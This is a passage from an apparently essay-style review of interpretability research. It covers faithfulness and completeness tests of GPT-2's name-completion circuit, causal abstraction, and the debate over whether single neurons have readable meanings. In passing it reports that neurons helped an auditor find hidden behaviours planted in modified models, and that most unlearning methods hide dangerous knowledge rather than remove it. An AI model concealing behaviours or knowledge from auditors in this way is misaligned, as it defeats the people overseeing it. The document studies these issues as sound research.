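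- **Faithfulness.** The gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit's own logit difference was 3.56 − 0.46 = 3.10, and 3.10 / 3.56 is 87 per cent.
- **Completeness.** The circuit and the model should stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
- **Minimality.** Every head should matter. For each head there should be some set K such that, once K is gone, removing the head as well changes the circuit's score noticeably.

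Completeness is meant to detect redundancy, as in the previous section's network, where two neurons each copy the input. A circuit containing only the first neuron is perfectly faithful. But if K is that neuron, removing K leaves the circuit empty, while the model still works because the second neuron also copies the input.

The circuit passed the minimality test, since every head changed the score by at least 1 per cent of its original value for some choice of K. It did not pass the completeness test. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so the researchers sampled some. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but the researchers also searched for bad cases and reported a gap of 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference.

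Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, so by that measure alone the smaller circuit, with half the heads, is better. They preferred the larger one because it did much better on completeness when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for bad cases, the two circuits did about equally badly.

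### The same circuit with a different score

The 87 per cent figure depends on several choices that other researchers might reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, counted six such choices and found that no two of seven earlier studies had made all six the same way. They then rescored the name circuit, by then the most studied circuit in any language model.

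One choice is whether to ablate heads or edges. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes what a single component receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Scores fell when they used activations from single three-name sentences (resample ablation) instead of averages, and also when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the wrong name.

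The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100 per cent. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 300, which average 187.5. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the real data, where the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts. An average near 100 per cent can therefore hide large errors in both directions.

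This happens with other circuits too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of how models handle ambiguous sentences, reports scores of 348 per cent for one circuit and 7 per cent for another.

Some of the disagreement between ablations is legitimate, because they measure different things. Zeroing a component removes everything it contributes, including the information that a name is due, while mean ablation leaves that information in place. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this on tiny transformers whose weights come from a known program. In one of them, a connection carries only the positions of tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Three automated methods that had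 seemed to miss the true circuit recovered it perfectly once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it. Readers can therefore interpret and check a faithfulness score, such as 87 per cent, only if they know which ablation produced it.

### Tests that the circuit failed

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a circuit into statistical tests with thresholds fixed in advance. Their three strict tests were:

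- **Equivalence.** On a random sentence, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the model as the reverse (between 40 and 60 per cent of the time).
- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge of the circuit should do more damage than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and then removed pieces of them.

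They applied the three tests to six circuits. The two that came from transformers compiled from known programs passed all three. The name circuit failed all three, and removing about 20 per cent of its edges did not reduce its faithfulness much. Wang and colleagues had found every head necessary, but they had tested heads instead of edges, and for each head they were free to choose a set K that made it look important.

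The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit scoring 0.01 lower than the model on every sentence would fail it, although nobody would call that a bad explanation. Shi and colleagues therefore added more lenient tests, which compare the circuit with random ones. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits, even those containing 90 per cent of the model's edges.

The three-step algorithm always gives the right name, but GPT-2 occasionally doesn't, and an explanation of the model should cover both cases. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) later tested how often the circuit chooses the same name as the model. Under mean ablation, the two agreed on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it gets wrong. Always picking the unrepeated name would match the model on all of the first group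 and none of the second, so on this measure the circuit is only a little more informative than the rule it is supposed to implement.

To recover the missing errors, Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add back to the circuit at particular token positions, and settled on 63 additions. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Adding the same number of random heads helped less. So the original circuit had left out real parts of the computation, and leaving them out had barely changed the average logit difference.

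### How much discovered circuits vary

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand. Most newer work uses automated methods, which estimate how much each edge matters on each example, average the estimates over a dataset and keep the highest-scoring edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026, first released in October 2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the data. They used three tasks, including the name task, and three models, GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights. For each, they drew 100 datasets by sampling the original examples with replacement, and reran the whole search on each dataset.

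They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Resampling the data with replacement gave an average of 0.561, about what two circuits of 100 edges score if they share 72 (72/128). They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only above 0.8. Entirely new datasets of the same kind gave 0.790 and paraphrased prompts 0.799, so resampling with replacement was the hardest test. One likely reason is that such a sample contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct original examples, and more data might help.

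Changing the method could matter even more. On the name task in one Llama model, a different way of estimating the effect of edges produced a circuit with an overlap of just 0.071 with the typical one. These circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, so changing a few edges can greatly reduce the overlap.

Some of the variation comes from the network rather than the method. When the researchers computed the effects in GPT-2 exactly instead of approximating them, an edge's effect still varied between sentences by about half its average size. The index also counts trivial and vital edges equally, so the vital edges may be stable even though the circuit as a whole varies. None of this tests the hand-built circuit directly. But anyone who runs an automated search once and publishes the result as "the circuit" is reporting only one of many quite different circuits the search could have found.

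### Backup heads and overdetermination

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads now supplied the name. They had expected the model to fail. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has more than one sufficient cause, as when two people each fire a fatal shot. Ablation is a poor guide in such cases. Here, ablation alone would have suggested that the name movers hardly matter, although path patching had shown that they have the largest direct effect on the answer. The same caution may apply to the sentiment neuron, since the small effect of removing it doesn't prove that the intact network didn't use it.

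Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. Part of the explanation may be simpler. Head 7 in layer 10, one of the negative name movers, stopped lowering the right name's score once the name movers were gone. McDougall and colleagues later identified it as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a word that earlier parts of the model already predict. Without the name movers, those earlier parts predict the right name less strongly, so the head lowers its score less, and the total recovers without any head taking over.

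At least two of the eight backups cannot be reacting to the loss of the name movers. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a re-examination of this kind of self-repair, points out that these two heads are in the same layer as two of the name movers, so a change to those name movers cannot reach them. The third name mover is in a later layer, so it cannot affect them either. Apart from a final rescaling, the two heads contribute the same after the knockout as they did before it.

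### Tens of thousands of explanations for a light switch

Unlike overdetermination, which is a fact about the network, non-identifiability is a limit of the evidence, which fits several incompatible explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how severe this problem can be by using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, the hallway-light function, and searched it in two ways.

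They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. Eighty-five of the possible sub-networks computed the function perfectly on their own. For each one, they listed every way of reading the neurons as logic gates (such as "and" or "or") that was consistent with the activations. This gave about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

Then they worked in reverse, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that might implement them. A place passed only if changing its neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step of the algorithm. This causal test is much stricter than matching outputs, yet 159 places passed it perfectly, including matches for both algorithms. Networks A and B in the first section compute the light in different ways, whereas here a single network fitted two accounts of how it worked.

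The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

One can object that the function has only four clean inputs, which is very little behaviour for an explanation to get wrong, and that many of the 85 circuits would presumably fail a completeness test. Real tasks offer far more chances to refute a bad account. Méloux and colleagues reply that someone should show that the problem goes away with scale, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They also doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would settle the matter, since a rival may be only one neuron larger. (For small networks, some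 researchers have tried to choose between explanations by proof.)

They leave open whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict and control a network could likewise accept more than one explanation of it. But it would then be misleading to claim to have found the algorithm the network uses.

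### Causal abstraction, and maps that do the work themselves

The causal test in that experiment comes from causal abstraction, a theory intended to define when a network implements an algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with its intermediate variables and a map from the network's activations to those variables. In an interchange intervention, the researcher sets a variable to the value it would have on another input, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the algorithm and the network give the same output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which they do.

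The algorithm "count the switches that are up, and subtract two if both are" predicts the strange output that patching produced in network A in the first section. If only the left switch is up, but "both" is set to the value it has when both switches are up, the algorithm gives 1 − 2 = −1, and so does the network.

In larger networks a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually let a computer search for a rotation of the activations that lines up with the algorithm. A rotation is a linear map, but nothing in the theory's definition requires linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what follows if any reversible map will do. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions:

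- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The fit is perfect for all interventions that use values real inputs can produce. Roughly, the second condition means that each input produces different activations. A complicated enough map can therefore work out the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable itself and, after the intervention, pick activations that lead to the required output. The map requires the network only to distinguish between inputs, because the map computes the algorithm.

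Network A fails the second condition, because its two neurons have the same values for "left only" as for "right only". So no map, however complicated, could match the network to an algorithm that first stores the state of the left switch. But Sutter and colleagues also proved that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy this condition.

They then trained such maps on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million weights, using a simple algorithm for the name task with a single variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because those models fail its last condition. With linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and it roughly followed the model's ability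 at the task during training.

Two results limit the damage. The non-linear map's accuracy was low on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training, which suggests that it had memorised facts about particular names. On another task, one of the three algorithms the researchers tried stayed at about 50 per cent accuracy with every kind of map. They think their map was too small for it, but the result shows that a map which exists in theory may be hard to find.

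The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, allows only linear maps of bounded size in its definition of a representation. This rules out the trivial cases but assumes that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for that assumption, reporting that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks have them. Sutter and colleagues, however, see strong evidence in the literature that some concepts are stored non-linearly. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may be performing part of the task itself.

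I think the restriction is reasonable as long as researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test the map on unseen inputs and random networks.

### What is left of the original account

The 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. Wang and colleagues had evidence of this from the start, and the missing errors confirmed it. The circuit also contains edges it doesn't need. Later work has refined other parts of the account without overturning them. The 87 per cent figure is now understood to apply to only one kind of ablation, and "backup" seems to cover several different things, some of which aren't backups.

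The central story has held up better: some heads detect the repeated name, others turn attention away from it, and the name movers copy what remains. None of the later tests contradicts it, and it also passed a kind of test that was not used to discover it. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away, and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the increase. They admit that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. The result is better evidence for the algorithm than for the particular heads, where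 the evidence still comes from patching.

Circuit claims can therefore be falsified, and researchers, including those who proposed this circuit, have falsified parts of it. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the storytelling complaint. The complaint does apply to the looser claim that often replaces the result, "GPT-2 completes names with this circuit", because a defender who can freely choose the ablation, score and map could protect that claim from almost any contrary evidence.

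## Whether single neurons have readable meanings: two accounts of the same evidence

The circuit for completing names consists of attention heads. Wang and colleagues left alone GPT-2's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain its neurons. For years, much of the field thought there was little point in reading these neurons one at a time, partly because of a neuron in an image model. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had made that neuron famous withdrew his explanation of it.

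### The neuron for cats and cars

InceptionV1 is an early version of the object-recognition network in the saliency experiments. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied its neurons one by one, and in *Zoom In* (2020) they described many that they could interpret, such as curve detectors. But one neuron responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, which is one that seems to have several unrelated functions. The blog essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used it to explain the problem to general readers.

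Superposition offered a reason for such neurons, since a network can represent more concepts if it lets them overlap. But overlapping concepts can interfere with each other. In the first section's example, two neurons represent French text as (1, 0), code as (−0.5, 0.87) and legal prose as (−0.5, −0.87). A later neuron can measure how much French is present by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the French direction and adding the results. Pure French scores 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two, and replacing negative scores with zero removes this interference. But a French page with code in it gives (0.5, 0.87), which scores only about 0.5 for French and 0.5 for code. Superposition therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together.

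On this theory, a network short of neurons uses the same neuron for cats and cars only because the two rarely interfere with each other. Olah and Cammarata also found a circuit in which this seemed to happen, with a car feature spreading into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing "car" there so that later neurons could recover it, for example by combining the dog neurons so that the dog part cancelled out. In 2022 a team that included Olah trained tiny networks on artificial data and found that superposition can occur.

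Neurons in language models looked less interpretable. In 2023 a rater at Anthropic scored neurons from a small model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to explain another model's neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of them were interpretable. Much of the field concluded that it had to untangle the neurons, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), before it could interpret them.

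### What Cammarata withdrew

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that he and his colleagues misread the evidence. He calls the piece an informal essay and a working hypothesis. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review, he thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common. This should be easy to check, because a bare V should then activate the neuron and a picture of a car without the V should not.

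Cammarata objects that nothing in the network reads the combination of dog neurons in the car circuit back out. A probe could presumably find "car" in those neurons, but it could also find the left switch in the idle neuron described in the first section. If no later neuron recovers the car, the network is not storing it there in any useful sense, and the car feature just happens to contribute to some dog neurons. Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he saw and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another.

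He also retrained InceptionV1 with some newer techniques for helping deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. The share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100 per cent. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed them the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular cars.

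This is the strongest evidence in the essay, because it contradicts what the superposition theory predicted about small networks. The implications for the original InceptionV1 are less clear, since the better design could have removed superposition that was present in the original. Cammarata responds that he also retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons as they developed. He found that they expanded to cover reasonable neighbouring features, although he relied on his own judgment of what was reasonable.

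Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways neurons can be polysemantic without it. The simplest is a rotation. Suppose two neurons represent cats as (0.71, 0.71) and cars as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the directions are at right angles, so the concepts do not interfere, and the network represents no more concepts than it has neurons.

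Other work on InceptionV1 suggests the opposite. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied SAEs to the early layers and split some of the polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. It also found curve detectors for angles that no single neuron seemed to cover. A defender of superposition would say the SAE had separated features that the neurons had combined. Cammarata could reply that one can always divide a broad concept into narrower ones, as a larger network does by itself. This reply explains the split neurons better than it explains the missing curve detectors.

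### What counts as one job

For language models, the essay's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Each neuron in this model computes two numbers, a "gate" and an "up" value. It passes the gate through a function called SiLU, which leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, and then multiplies the result by the up value to get its activation. A gate of 3 and an up value of 2 give an activation of about 5.7, while 3 and −2 give about −5.7. With a gate of −3, the activation is close to zero for either up value. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the model's running vector for that token. Because a negative activation adds the opposite of what a positive one does, Cammarata treats each neuron as two "poles" and examines them separately.

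He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the other 2 to 4 per cent. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of weights.

The 90 per cent is far higher than the 1.7 per cent from 2023, but the two figures come from different models, tools and definitions. Cammarata warns against taking the 90 per cent too seriously, because it depends on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored. One neuron, for example, responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The figure also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether responding to similar idioms in two languages is one job or two. He included it partly because early readers felt lost without a number. In the small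 samples he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations.

Some neurons appeared to have a second function only because of errors in the tool used to identify their functions. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until someone noticed that it often predicted that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

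He explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows offshoots like a branch. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This account of that neuron's history is quite convincing, because one can watch it happen during training. The risk in applying it to all neurons is that some chain of associations connects almost any two concepts, and if every chain counts, no neuron could ever be an arbitrary mixture. For example, researchers at Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, found a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second role involving tornadoes. The two words end in the same letters, and Colorado also has tornadoes. Someone could use either fact to call the roles related, but neither would be evidence unless it predicted something.

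### Neuron descriptions written by AI agents

A large model has far too many neurons for people to study by hand, so Goodfire used AI agents, which are language models that can plan and run experiments on their own. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, had agents investigate neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write a short description of each. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a router in each layer sends every token to a few of many groups of neurons. The paper lists three findings that would have counted against interpreting neurons individually.

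| What would have counted against neurons | What the researchers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons rarely have an identifiable role | Set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero | The model's prediction error (its loss) rose by 2.9 per cent |
| A neuron's strong activations have nothing in common | Traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, then grouped the cases into "modes" | Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect |
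| No description is precise enough to predict the neuron | Gave the description to another language model | It could tell whether the neuron would be active on a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy against random text |

Writing down what would have refuted the claim is good practice, and Leavitt and Morcos would approve. But the three conditions have no numerical thresholds, so it is hard to say how many mixed neurons would have refuted it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

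The first test also measures sparsity rather than meaning. It shows that the model can do without most weak activations, which would be useful to know even if the strong ones were unreadable. Repeating an analysis on random directions, each a fixed mixture of many neurons, can show whether neurons are special. If the mixtures look just as coherent, the coherence comes from the method. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons do, but the headline 95 per cent comes from a comparison with random text.

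That comparison is fairly easy, because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so a description that gets the general topic right will do well. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on one passage in a thousand, and the judging model misjudges 5 per cent of the passages that activate it and 5 per cent of those that don't. In 100,000 passages, the model would find 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron, but it would also flag 4,995 of the others. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah, or passages about Colorado on which the neuron stays inactive. It would also help to run the procedure on a model with random weights, since Heap and colleagues found that automated explanations of SAE features scored about as well there as on trained models.

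Two other tests in the study are more demanding. In one, the judging model used the description to simulate the neuron token by token, and the researchers put the simulated values into the network. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, a model used the descriptions to write new passages, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A vague description would be unlikely to produce such passages. But the result shows only that a description captures something that activates the neuron, and it may not cover everything that does.

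Agents make these checks more important, because a better language model is better both at finding what a neuron does and at producing a plausible link between unrelated passages. Part of the rise since 2023 could come from such links, unless the descriptions are tested on passages that the agent was not given.

The choice of passages also matters because safety researchers most want to anticipate unexpected behaviour, and ordinary text produces little of it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on odd tokens that make models misbehave, and on jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). It also suggests a standard, that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

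### What a neuron adds to the output

Most descriptions of neurons concern the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the model's output. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose researchers had done much to develop the case for superposition.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who listed these inputs would call the neuron polysemantic because they include both hacking and scripture, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases. An earlier automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

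Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This bears on superposition more directly than the 90 per cent figure, because a neuron that helped to store two unrelated concepts would add some of one whenever it was active for the other, and other neurons would have to cancel the surplus. Such mixtures seem to be rare, but somebody still has to decide which concepts are unrelated, so the problem of what counts as one thing remains.

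They also tested two other reasons for giving up on neurons. One was that representations seem to change from layer to layer, but when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The other was that facts are spread over many neurons. They confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could still understand what they represented.

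In their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) test whether single neurons are useful in practice. Single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. They also helped to produce a result that somebody could act on: most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, seem to hide it instead.

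### How many neurons it takes

Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had asked in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* whether neurons could serve as the parts of a circuit. Their task required Llama 3.1 8B to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each version of the task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the most important neurons, then tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

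They measured faithfulness in much the same way as Wang and colleagues, but defined completeness differently, as the share of the model's performance that remains without the circuit. Suppose the right verb form leads the wrong one by 4 in the full model, by 0.2 without the circuit, and by 0 with every unit under study ablated. The completeness score is then 0.2/4, or 0.05. A lower score is better because it means that little of the mechanism lies outside the circuit. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, which made the neuron circuit as sparse as a circuit of SAE features.

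Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs over neurons, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. The earlier studies ablated the outputs of the MLP layers, which already mix the contributions of all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating how much each neuron matters closed the rest of the gap. The factor of 100 suggests that neurons are a natural set of coordinates and not just a convenient one. This is plausibly because the network applies its nonlinear step to each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to line concepts up with neurons.

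A sparse set of neurons is not necessarily readable. Arora and colleagues also used mean ablation for their main scores, so Miller and colleagues' warnings about faithfulness apply. They went further in another task, where the model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and changing them changed the answer.

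Verb agreement is a very narrow task, and ordinary text requires far more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in error as Goodfire and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it had to keep rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

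Someone would need 33 days of continuous reading, at ten seconds per description, to learn what 286,000 neurons were doing for one token. An AI agent could read faster, and most of those neurons may not matter for any particular question. But describing every part doesn't make the explanation of the whole short, a difficulty that Potts also left unanswered in his defence of the field.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure flatters its model a little. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer has one that is always on, and Goodfire left it untouched. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8 per cent. If one ranks all the neurons together, it needs 12 per cent to stay within the same error. The post's title goes further than its evidence, because it measures how many neurons a model needs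 and not whether they have clear meanings. Its author plans a separate study to test the 90 per cent claim.

### Potts, Hilton and Nanda object

Cammarata's essay drew an unusually warm response for a piece on the inner workings of neural networks. Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history". Some readers hoped it would let companies find out why AI agents misbehave and prevent it.

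Three researchers were less impressed, according to *Media Monitor*. Potts, who had defended interpretability against its sceptics a year earlier, said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Calling it a hunch was fair in October, before the technical results came out, but the November studies have since tested parts of it. He is still right that the problems are no easier, judging by the rising neuron counts.

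Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a group that works on mathematical estimates of network behaviour, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent because they measure different things, just as someone can know what nearly every word in a contract means and still have no idea what it commits them to. Hilton's percentage is presumably no more exact than Cammarata's, since there is no agreed way to measure how much of a network we understand.

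Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports his complaint that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata agrees some people have taken his claims too far. He accepts that the work is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

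Goodfire sells interpretability, so it gains if customers believe that networks are readable. This is a reason to want outside replications, but its commercial interest favours optimism about interpretability in general more than it favours neurons over sparse autoencoders. *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a page by the investor Sequoia Capital, advertises the company's "breakthrough results in resolving superposition through sparse autoencoders". Goodfire could have kept selling that solution without announcing that the problem never existed. Studies from other organisations, by Arora and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap, also support parts of the case.

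### A six-year story, or a claim that evidence overturned

The storytelling complaint fits the first part of this history well. Anyone could reproduce the observation that a neuron responded to cats and cars, but hardly anyone tested the explanation that came with it. The second piece of evidence was a single circuit. InceptionV1 was public, and people in 2020 already had the methods to check whether any later neuron recovered the car signal. The toy experiments of 2022 showed that superposition could happen, not that it explained this network. Meanwhile, the theory shaped what a large part of the field worked on.

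On the other hand, the claim was falsifiable. It implied that later neurons would recover the hidden concept and that smaller networks would be more mixed, and both implications appear to have failed in InceptionV1. The person who reported the failure had helped to propose the theory. But falsifiability does little good until someone tests the claim, and in this case that took six years.

It is too early to say that the same has happened to superposition in language models. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both accounts could be partly right. She expects something like superposition in the running vector that connects the layers, but not in the neurons. All the layers have to communicate through that vector, so the need to save space is much greater there. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference,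 and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved.

The rival programme, which looks for features instead of neurons, also has evidence. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) derives predictions from the assumption that models contain basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, many features in a small SAE should reappear in all the larger ones, and SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both datasets. The predictions held for SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two large embedding models (models that turn text into vectors). This is evidence against the view that SAE features merely split without limit as the SAE grows. It does not show that single neurons are unreadable, since a network could have both stable features and readable neurons.

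### The measurement that would decide

In both accounts, a neuron can respond to several things. The accounts differ on why those things share a neuron, and on whether the network relies on combinations of neurons to represent concepts unrelated to the neurons' individual meanings. Counting neurons with "one main job" cannot settle either question while each side uses its own definition of a job.

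The car circuit suggests a better measurement. Researchers would choose a few hundred concepts that a model is known to use, before looking at how it represents them. For each concept, they would measure what share of its effect on later layers passes through neurons whose descriptions mention it or something close to it, and what share passes through combinations of neurons that seem to be about other things. In InceptionV1, for example, they would measure how much the network's later recognition of cars depends on the dog neurons. If the second share is large across many concepts, and later neurons recover the concept from the combination, the superposition account is right about those neurons. If the second share is close to zero, Cammarata is right. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1 per cent is the closest existing measurement, but it covers what single neurons add, not what later neurons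 recover from groups of them.

An easier test would address the vagueness of "related." Raters would see pairs of concepts, some from the same neuron and some from two different neurons, without being told which. Same-neuron pairs should seem much more closely related than the others if neurons grow by recursive generalization, but no more closely related if networks pack concepts arbitrarily. The different-neuron pairs would also show how often chance produces a pair as suggestive as "Colorado and tornadoes."

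## Proofs about small trained networks

Researchers arguing about circuits and neurons repeatedly return to the question of how to score an explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a score that leaves less to researchers' discretion. They reasoned that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. By their measure, an explanation is better the more it shortens the proof without weakening the guarantee.

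### Cost and tightness

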